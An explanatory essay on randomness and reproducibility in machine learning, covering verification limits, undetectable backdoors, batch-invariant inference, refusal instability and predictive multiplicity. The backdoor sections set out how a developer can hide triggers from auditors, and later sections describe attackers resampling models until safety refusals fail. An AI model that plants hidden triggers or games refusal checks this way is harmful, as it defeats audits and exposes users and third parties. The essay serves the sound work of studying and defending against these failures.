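For open-ended tasks, critics object that there is no specification to check against. A chatbot should not give harmful medical advice, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful advice from helpful. The competition's safeNLP problems show how far researchers have got with language. The proposers start from sentences of a known kind, such as users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and generate rewordings of each. A language model turns every version into a list of numbers, which the proposers reduce to 30 and treat as a point. They then draw the smallest box around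 these points, and the verifier has to prove that a network with 128 hidden units classifies every point in the box correctly.

A successful proof rules out a misclassification anywhere in that box. It cannot establish that the box contains every way of asking the question, because the proposers built the box from a finite list of rewordings. It also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply. The proposers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems, which seems a sensible and modest aim. The objection therefore doesn't undermine guaranteed safety for collision avoidance and similar tasks, where people can write down what must not happen. It is much stronger for general assistants, whether or not they give the same answer every time.

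### Faults that somebody has hidden

Verification checks properties that somebody thought to state, so a dishonest developer could plant a fault that no customer thinks to ask about. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. It can then sell applicants guaranteed approval by telling them what tiny changes to make to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The classifier is deterministic, and on ordinary applications it is as accurate as one without a backdoor.

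Goldwasser and colleagues prove two theorems about whether the bank could notice. The theorems differ in what the bank is allowed to examine, and each depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography or complexity theory.

| | The bank tests outputs | The bank also inspects the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
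| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random data, are hard |
| What no efficient method can do | Find an input on which the honest and the backdoored model differ | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

Both proofs work by reduction, which means showing that a successful detector would also solve a problem that experts believe no efficient method can solve. For the bank that only tests outputs, the problem is forging a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoor's trigger is tied to such a signature, so a tester who found an input that sets it off would have forged one. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the input, and running more tests doesn't help unless the number is astronomical.

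An expert who read the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it in this case. Their other theorem shows that, for simpler models, even reading the weights would not reveal the tampering. The dishonest company replaces the random numbers that training starts from with others that look random but have a hidden structure. It then trains the model exactly as agreed, on the agreed data. If an inspector could tell the finished model from an honest one, anybody could detect the hidden structure by training a model from the numbers and handing it to the inspector. The proof assumes that no efficient method can detect that structure.

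This theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers networks in which training adjusts only the final layer and leaves the random numbers in the hidden layer unchanged. Developers of large models train all the layers, and the theorem does not establish whether this kind of backdoor would survive that. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

The theorem also limits verification. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that small changes to the input cannot fool. If somebody can backdoor the method undetectably, each classifier trained without the backdoor has a backdoored version that no efficient test can distinguish from it, even though every input to the backdoored version can be altered to get a wrong answer. A correct verifier must never certify the backdoored version. If it could efficiently certify the classifiers without the backdoor,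 its results would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. So for these models and for changes as large as the trigger needs, even an honest developer could not get an efficient certificate. NP-completeness alone would not imply this, because it concerns only the worst case.

An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore cannot rule out a backdoor in any model, and reading the weights may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, and could supply the random numbers for training itself. Replaying the training exactly, as Chen and colleagues did for several models, would not be enough, because a replay would reproduce tampered random numbers as accurately as untampered ones. Chance matters a great deal in this example, but only during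 training, before the model has returned any output.

### Removing a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger

The bank might also disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training may not work, because a developer can rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same but the standard training method no longer changes its weights. The bank could instead add randomness to a deterministic classifier by running it on slightly noisy copies of each input and averaging the results, a technique related to randomized smoothing. The researchers show that this works if the correct answers change smoothly with the input and the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

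In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan study how to remove backdoors without detecting them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Kaneko recommends that approach when the defender has no representative examples of the trigger, and asks what a defender can achieve with them.

Kaneko considers an attacker who works only by poisoning, or tampering with training data, and assumes that the rule for what counts as a trigger can reach the model only through the labels on the training examples. The attacker wants the model to recognize new triggers as well as the ones in the data, so the training has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn a rule, the defender can't learn it efficiently, but the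 attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four LLMs of 7 to 9 billion parameters on lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, and both sides' models scored between 48% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule. Because the lists had only 16 numbers, the experiment shows what ordinary training fails to learn but does not test full cryptographic hardness, so the general claim rests on the proof.

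Kaneko points out that a defender with full access to the model and its settings can reproduce any random numbers the attacker could rely on, so random output does not help the attacker.

The defender still needs labeled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. Kaneko tested an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely triggers, on backdoors whose trigger rule required several particular strings to appear together. The examples it found were good enough to reconstruct rules of up to eight strings to within 5% error, but with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

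This answers the original worry as it applies to outsiders who can only add bad examples to the training data. They cannot use poisoned labels to install a trigger rule that is too hard for a well-informed defender to learn. As Kaneko says, this does not contradict the 2022 theorems, in which the attacker modifies the model directly or chooses the random numbers. The result is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does little to help the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, because the company that trained the bank's classifier controlled the whole process and the bank has never seen a trigger.

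## Experiments that switch output randomness off

Proofs cover whole classes of models, but an experiment can test the effect of chance more directly by taking one trained LLM, keeping its weights fixed and changing only the randomness in its outputs. Greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token, is the obvious way to remove that randomness, but it does not make most LLM services repeatable.

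### Why greedy decoding still varies

Because computers round, a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports that when an LLM generates text, the programs running on the GPU normally combine their results in a fixed order, whichever of the GPU's processing units, or cores, finishes first. This contradicts many engineers' belief that the order changes because the cores work in parallel and the first to finish adds to the total first. When the company had a GPU multiply the same two large matrices a thousand times, every result was identical to the last bit.

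The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, there are enough sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. If it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. On a machine that rounds to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if one core adds the numbers in turn, but to 1,010 if a second core adds the two 4s first.

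Someone who sends the same question at a busy time and at a quiet time can therefore get different raw scores from the same weights. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but nondeterministic for a single user, who neither sees nor controls the other requests. Servers that use other kinds of processors have the same problem.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Software that does this is called "batch-invariant". If it has to split a sum of 1,000 terms, for example, it always makes three pieces of 256 terms and one of 232. Ordinary software might make four equal pieces one time and two another, depending on how many cores are free.

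To test the remedy, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. Ordinary software produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical. The company tried only one prompt, but the model, prompt and temperature were the same in both halves of the test, so the changing order of addition must have caused the variation.

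Making outputs repeatable slowed the server. A smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. After the company improved one component, the time fell to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with ordinary software. The company had not put much effort into speed, so better engineering may reduce the difference.

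### What rounding does to test scores

Queens is part of New York City, so a reader may not care which version appears. Small differences matter more if they change whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics and programming problems to four LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. For the main comparison, the researchers used greedy decoding and ran each model on 12 setups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size.

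They also compared three number formats. BF16, which is common in commercial use, keeps so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as 1. FP16 keeps slightly more digits and FP32 many more. The table shows how much the results of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, varied between setups. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 is a larger and more varied set.

| Format | Accuracy on AIME'24 (standard deviation, percentage points) | Accuracy on MATH500 (standard deviation, percentage points) | Answer length on AIME'24 (average standard deviation, tokens) |
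|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 5,990 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues summarize the first column as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the variation. With 12 setups, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst scores were at least 17 points apart. A laboratory could report a gap that large as progress when it had only changed machines. However, a single AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers are enough to produce the gap. On MATH500, the standard deviation was only about one point, even though more than 90% of the answers differed in wording between setups. Most of those differences either did not change the final answer or canceled out over the whole set.

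The reasoning models varied most. They write longer answers, which gives two runs more chances to diverge, and their two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" came first at the same point, with 46.65% against 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words.

FP32 makes the rounding errors smaller but does not keep the order of addition constant. On MATH500, 2.2% of answers still differed somewhere. FP32 also doubles the memory and time a model needs, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. Batch-invariant software keeps the order constant without reducing the errors. Its outputs repeat exactly,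 but a different GPU or software version may still give a different result.

Rounding also affects systems that draw their tokens at random. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports token probabilities measured in four models on Nvidia and Huawei GPUs while different batches of other questions ran alongside. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, by similar amounts in all four models, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. A fixed seed is therefore not enough to repeat a sampled text, because a small shift in the probabilities can make the same random number select a different token.

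In sampled tests, though, the random draws cause much of the variation. Yuan and colleagues ran the same reasoning model on AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged its accuracy over repeated runs. With 16 runs per problem in BF16, the average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between setups. With 64 runs this fell to 0.4 points, lower than the 0.7 points for FP32. If rounding were still the main cause, FP32 should have varied less, because it rounds more finely than BF16.

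### Refusals that change from run to run

A model that sometimes refuses a dangerous request and sometimes answers it is a more serious problem than one that only varies its wording. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how often this happens in four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, repeating each request 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

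Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 settings. Each column of the next table compares only the five replies that a request received at one temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
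| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

On average, 7.8% of requests changed label at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Most of the instability at temperature 1 therefore comes from random sampling, which greedy decoding removes. The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so something else must have caused the changes at temperature zero.

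Rounding is part of the cause. Llama gave exactly the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge is another part, because it ran at its default temperature of 1 and could give different labels to the same text. When all five replies were identical, Larsen found that the judge still gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 requests with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. The judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature zero. If it was just as inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81, but requests with identical replies may not be typical. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

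How often a label changes also depends on how finely the judge sorts the replies. The average over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. The most unstable requests were for copyrighted text. Larsen identified 112 of these by keyword, and 89% were unstable by his measure, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies to a request had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Much of the variation therefore concerns borderline requests, which people might disagree about too.

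These models are small by 2026 standards, and Larsen does not claim that the figures apply to larger ones. He also used plain requests, without the tricks people use to get around a model's training.

### Replies that greedy decoding never shows

Twenty replies are enough to find common failures but will miss many rare ones. If a model gives a certain kind of reply with probability q, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in k runs is

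1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The part in brackets is the probability that a single run does not produce the reply, and raising it to the power k gives the probability that none of the k runs does.

| Probability per reply | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 26% |

A tester needs about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs with probability q, which means 300 runs for a probability of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. In Larsen's tests, a model that complies with a request 1% of the time would probably have refused it in all 20 settings and so looked perfectly stable. The share of requests whose label changes would rise if he used more seeds.

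Repeating a test reveals less under greedy decoding than under random sampling. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, and the first word determines whether it complies. With random sampling at temperature 1, it complies in 40% of runs. Under greedy decoding it always starts with "Sorry", so if the service is otherwise repeatable, it will refuse every time, even over a million runs.

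Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a risk. For example, a model that complies with a harmful request in 60% of sampled runs could comply in every greedy run. A greedy test correctly measures a service that uses greedy decoding, but it can overstate or understate the risk for a service that samples its tokens.

The same problem arises when people measure how much training text a model has memorized. A common kind of test gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. Under greedy decoding, each passage simply passes or fails. Consider two passages with 50 tokens left to produce:

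- In passage A, the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. With random draws, the probability of getting all 50 tokens right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
- In passage B, the model gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.99. It gives the remaining one 0.4, and a wrong token at the same place 0.5. Greedy decoding never reproduces the passage, because it always takes the wrong token at that place. With random draws, the probability is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4, or about 24%.

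A tester using greedy decoding would conclude that the model has memorized A but not B. Users of a chatbot that samples at temperature 1 would see B nearly 50 times as often as A. A tester who samples repeatedly needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing B, but about 580 for A.

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a given passage without generating any text. The tester feeds in the passage, looks up the probability of each correct token and multiplies the probabilities, as in the example. Output randomness doesn't affect the result, because these probabilities are fixed. This method doesn't work for a question such as "how often does the model help with this harmful request?", because too many different texts would count as help to list them all. The tester then has to sample outputs, as does anyone who can see only the text that a commercial service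 returns.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab considers variation under greedy decoding a fault that engineers should fix. It objects to the view that LLMs are probabilistic anyway, so a little more variation does no harm. A small numerical difference may indicate a real bug, and engineers who are used to such differences will miss the bug.

The company's best example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a training program makes the better ones more probable. The program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model often round differently, so the trainer works with slightly wrong probabilities for the answers it receives. In one experiment with mathematics problems, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training. The company removed the cause by making the two programs agree to the last bit,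 and training then went smoothly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

*Stochastic CHAOS*, a reply to the company, argues that an LLM is a probability distribution over texts, and that a single fixed output for each prompt hides most of what matters about it. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1% and the greedy reply is safe, a greedy test detects no risk, but an attacker who samples 16 replies has about a 15% chance of getting a harmful one. The paper also argues that greedy decoding hides abilities, because a model that fails a problem on its greedy attempt may solve it in some sampled attempts.

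The formula behind this argument is sound, but the paper's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In its main comparison of safety risks, Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful reply to 6% of attack prompts under greedy decoding, while at least one of eight sampled replies is harmful for 32%. The caption describes these results as simulations. The comparison is also between one attempt and eight. If sampling were no riskier per reply than greedy decoding, and every prompt had a 6% chance of a harmful reply each time, eight attempts would produce at least one harmful reply for 39% of prompts. The figures on hidden abilities have the same two weaknesses. The paper describes them as simulated, and a problem counts as solved if any of 16 sampled attempts is right.

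Larsen's data, which come from real replies and include the same Llama model, support only part of the argument. Labels changed more often at higher temperatures, as the paper's argument implies. But the share of replies that fully complied was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1. If greedy decoding generally hid harmful behavior, single replies should have become more harmful as the temperature rose. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be less coherent and so fail to give real help. Another possible reason is that greedy decoding exaggerates the risk on requests where the model is more likely to comply than refuse.

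An attacker who can keep asking has a better chance of success. Of the 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, 454 produced at least one compliant reply in the 20 settings. For these, Larsen estimates that an attacker would need a median of two attempts. That means the model typically complied about half the time, so these are not the rare failures that *Stochastic CHAOS* warns about. Twenty replies per combination are too few to reveal many rare failures, so these data can't establish how common they are.

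When an operator switches to repeatable greedy decoding, an attacker can no longer get a different reply by asking the same question again. The attacker can still try other wordings, and *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that once one works, it will work every time.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. *Stochastic CHAOS* accepts that exact repetition is indispensable for debugging and regression tests, which check that a software change has not broken anything. It objects to making exact repetition the normal way of running and judging LLMs. For most uses, it prefers the weaker goals of keeping the probabilities of different outputs the same and keeping the meaning acceptable when the wording varies.

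Batch-invariant software still allows sampling. It fixes the token probabilities, and a recorded seed then fixes the draws. A tester could run the same request with 300 different seeds, see how the replies vary, and later reproduce any of them exactly. The criticism in *Stochastic CHAOS* therefore applies to greedy decoding and to tests that use one reply per request, not to repeatable computation.

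In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) propose that, when deciding whether to trust a system, we should call it stochastic only if its outputs vary in a way that matters to the user's values or for reasons the user doesn't know about. In their example, a user asks an image generator for a grilled cheese sandwich. The user doesn't mind if the bread is different each time. But if the picture sometimes shows a cold sandwich, the system has failed to do what the user asked, and if it sometimes shows a kitten between two pieces of grilled cheese, the system has failed to represent what a sandwich is.

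They think removing all variation is a poor solution, because users would lose the benefit of seeing several options and might assume the one answer they always get is the only correct one. A single control for the amount of randomness, such as the temperature setting, isn't much better, because it can't separate variation in what the system takes a "sandwich" to be from variation in the size of the sandwich.

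This view explains why the experiments seem to differ so much in importance. Most readers don't care whether an answer says "Queens" or "New York City", but they do care whether a system refuses a dangerous request or helps with it. The condition about knowledge also fits the batch-size problem well. Chien and Danks describe a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather. Its designers could predict this, but the failures look random to an owner who doesn't know about the limit. Answers that change with how busy the server is look random to users in much the same way.

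Their definition is less helpful when the user is not the person at risk. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may be glad that a model's refusals vary, but other people bear the consequences, and a safety test has to consider their interests too. Testers also still have to find the variation that matters. Chien and Danks acknowledge that if a system does something unusual only once in 10,000 outputs, a user can't realistically discover this by trying it out.

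### Replay and regression tests

Suppose a customer complains that a chatbot gave dangerous advice. An engineer can reproduce the reply on the first attempt if the operator runs the chatbot on batch-invariant software and has kept the full input, the seed, and the versions of the model and software. Otherwise, a reply with a probability of 1% may take hundreds of attempts to reappear, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the customer made it up.

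The engineer can then experiment on the reply, for example by deleting one sentence from the customer's message and running the chatbot again with everything else unchanged. If the advice disappears, the deletion caused the change. This inference would be unsafe with ordinary greedy decoding. Larsen's Qwen 2.5 model produced at least two different texts for 82% of requests in five runs, even though the requests stayed the same.

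Regression tests benefit for the same reason. A developer who makes the server software faster can rerun thousands of saved requests, and if every reply matches the old one exactly, the change is harmless for those requests. This works only while the weights stay the same. A new version of the model may word almost every reply differently, so the developer has to decide whether the new replies are as good as the old ones. An automatic judge can help only if its labels are repeatable.

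The deletion experiment shows which sentence the dangerous advice depended on, but not why the model responds to that sentence as it does, or whether similar sentences would have the same effect. In the Feynman test, engineers can trace the split between "Queens" and "New York City" to the order of a few additions. That order mattered only because the model's weights had already made the two continuations almost equally probable, and batch-invariant software does not change the weights. Repeatable replies can also be harmful. A model that fully complied with every harmful request in all 20 settings would get a perfect score on Larsen's measure of stability.

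## Experiments that train the same model again

A lender can make a model's outputs fully repeatable and still not know whether training the model again from scratch would have produced the same decisions. To find out, researchers train many models for the same task, changing only the random seed or the sample of training data, and compare the models' decisions on each person. Comparing average accuracy isn't enough, because two models that are each right 75% of the time can be right about different people.

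### One applicant, many possible scores

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two credit applicants with overlapping scores in the example from Cooper, Frankle and De Sa average 640 and 620 over many training runs. Each applicant's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the lender's cut-off is 630. About 75% of the models would then give the first applicant a loan, and about 25% would give one to the second. Whichever model the lender picks, neither applicant learns that another random seed might have reversed the decision.

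Cooper, Frankle and De Sa argue that nobody can say which of these models is correct, because there is no true credit score to check against. But the overlap in scores doesn't prove that any model would reverse the two applicants' ranking. If each run raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, every model puts the applicants 20 points apart. The experiments therefore compare the same models on every person.

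Fixing the seed does not solve the problem, since the choice of seed is arbitrary. Fixing it may not even make training repeatable. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa cite experiments in which Qian and colleagues repeated training with the same seed and data, and measures of the models' fairness still varied by up to 12.6%.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Researchers usually test a model on examples of the same kind as its training data, held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on this test. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, each with a different random seed. They also made 30 versions of a larger classifier,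 BiT, that differed only in the random choices of the final training stage. They tested the models both in the usual way and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures that show familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ImageNet | Two versions disagree, ImageNet | Accuracy, ObjectNet | Two versions disagree, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 16.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% |
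| BiT | 86.2% | 6.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |

The ResNet-50 models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, yet two models gave different labels to 16% of the pictures on average. When the researchers pixelated the pictures, the standard deviation in accuracy rose to 2.4 points, and accuracy on the ordinary pictures did not predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that training had not determined how a model would handle such pictures, because the models failed in different ways. They should have failed in much the same way if the only problem had been that the pixelated pictures were too different from the training data.

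The same group retrained two medical classifiers ten times each. Versions of the one that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The accuracy of the other, which recognizes skin conditions, varied more than expected for one of four skin types (p = 0.03). This evidence is weaker because, with four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result like that about 11% of the time.

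Retraining samples only some of the models that a lender or court could have ended up with. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, instead searched systematically through linear classifiers for ones almost as accurate as the best. If such competing models give conflicting predictions, the task has predictive multiplicity. They measure it in two ways:

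- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if one competing model replaced the chosen one.
- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model.

In their toy example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Each of four classifiers is wrong about a different group and right about the rest, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, which makes the discrepancy 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everybody's prediction depends on which classifier is chosen. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can never exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 50% here and shrinks as the models get more accurate.

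Classifiers that predict rearrest about equally well can disagree about many people. Marx and colleagues used records of 5,380 people from a dataset that the news organization ProPublica published in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US courts. The best linear classifier was wrong about rearrest for a third of them. Switching to another classifier at most one percentage point less accurate could change up to 17% of the predictions (the discrepancy), and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one such classifier (the ambiguity). Across eight datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

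When Marx and colleagues looked only at 1,100 models trained by varying ordinary settings, the ambiguity on the same COMPAS data fell from 44% to 10%. Ordinary retraining can therefore miss many conflicts. But the full search includes models built specifically to reverse one person's prediction, which a developer might never produce by accident. The 44% is the share of people whose prediction *could* have been different, and it doesn't measure how likely a different prediction was for any of them.

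Multiplicity also affects explanations. Marx and colleagues show two classifiers that have the same error rates but different weights, and that make opposite predictions for one person in the data. An accurate explanation of one would contradict an accurate explanation of the other. Even models that agree on every yes-or-no decision can differ in the risks they estimate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives the example of a person whose risk is 9.3% according to one model and 40.0% according to another. The difference would matter if a lender used the estimate to set an interest rate.

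### Measuring agreement about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, estimate how much the prediction for a particular person depends on which random sample of the data a model is trained on. They trained 100 simple statistical models (logistic regressions) on different samples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another person.

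Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ models say yes and B₀ say no, out of B in total, there are B(B − 1)/2 pairs of models, and B₀B₁ of those pairs disagree. The self-consistency is therefore

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With 100 models split 60 to 40, there are 4,950 pairs, of which 60 × 40 = 2,400 disagree. The self-consistency is 1 − 2,400/4,950, or about 0.52.

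| Split among 100 models | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1.00 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.82 |
| 86 to 14 | 0.76 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.52 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.49 |

A majority of 60 out of 100 models is weak support for a decision, because two of those models picked at random would agree only slightly more often than two coin tosses. Agreement also does not measure accuracy, since all 100 models could agree and be wrong.

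Cooper and colleagues then trained 101 random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, on each of several datasets. On COMPAS, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people tested, so at most about 81 in 100 models agreed about each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, it was close to 0.5. On Old Adult, a census dataset that researchers use to predict income, self-consistency was above 0.9 for most people, but men's results were more arbitrary than women's.

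The logistic regressions show why removing random numbers from training would not be enough. For a given set of records, logistic regression normally has one best fit, whatever the seed, so the 100 models differed because they were trained on different samples of the data. A lender's records are also a sample, and with slightly different past customers, the same deterministic training could have produced a model that rejects somebody the current one accepts.

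### Retraining language models

Training an LLM 100 times is rarely affordable. LLMs first learn to predict text from a huge collection, during pretraining, and then go through shorter stages of further training, called fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning is expensive enough that comparisons over many seeds are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds in its own tests of how seeds affect a model's biases.

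*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with different seeds and tested them on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard sets of language tasks. Both the overall scores and the individual predictions varied. An illustration in the paper shows two models with 60% accuracy whose predictions overlap in 20% of cases. Two models that are each right 60% of the time must both be right in at least 20% of cases, so this is the smallest possible overlap and is better read as an extreme case than as a typical result.

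*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Early in training the models became more alike, then they moved sharply apart. Later, all but the smaller models slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. This is some reason to expect the seed to matter less for large LLMs than for the COMPAS models. However, the models converged less reliably on rare words and words that carry content than on common words such as "the", and a decision about a person may depend on a single content word.

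### Rejected everywhere

An arbitrary loan rejection does less harm if the next lender uses a different model. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa summarize an argument by Creel and Hellman that builds on this point. Creel and Hellman separate three meanings of "arbitrary" (unpredictable, unconstrained and unreasonable). They conclude that arbitrariness isn't wrong in itself, but that it is wrong to apply the same arbitrary rule so widely that it shuts a person out of many important opportunities for no good reason.

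Cooper, Frankle and De Sa object that Creel and Hellman treat algorithms as reproducible, when training often isn't. They are right about training, but a job applicant deals only with the finished model, whose outputs are repeatable. If many employers use the same model, that repeatability makes an applicant rejected by one of them more likely to be rejected by the others.

Employers can buy different models, but that helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions. If a question has three wrong options and two models both get it wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. Across all pairs of 71 LLMs, the average was 60%. In a second dataset, with 349 LLMs and more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42%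 of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong option is often closer to the truth than the others.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 LLMs. Suppose 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the top quarter of applicants. If they all rank people with the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each ranks people independently at random, that share is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used an LLM picked at random from the 20, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

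Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked where such agreement comes from. They tested ten open LLMs of 14 to 35 billion parameters, both straight after pretraining (the base version) and after the later stages known as post-training (the finished version). The models repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person in fewer than half of 20 trials.

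The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the finished models 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement on things other than race, gender and age. These were probably skills and other qualifications, which the finished models gave more weight. But the finished models also shared a bias against older people. They excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be 22 to 35. In the one model family with published intermediate versions, the age bias came from fine-tuning on example answers.

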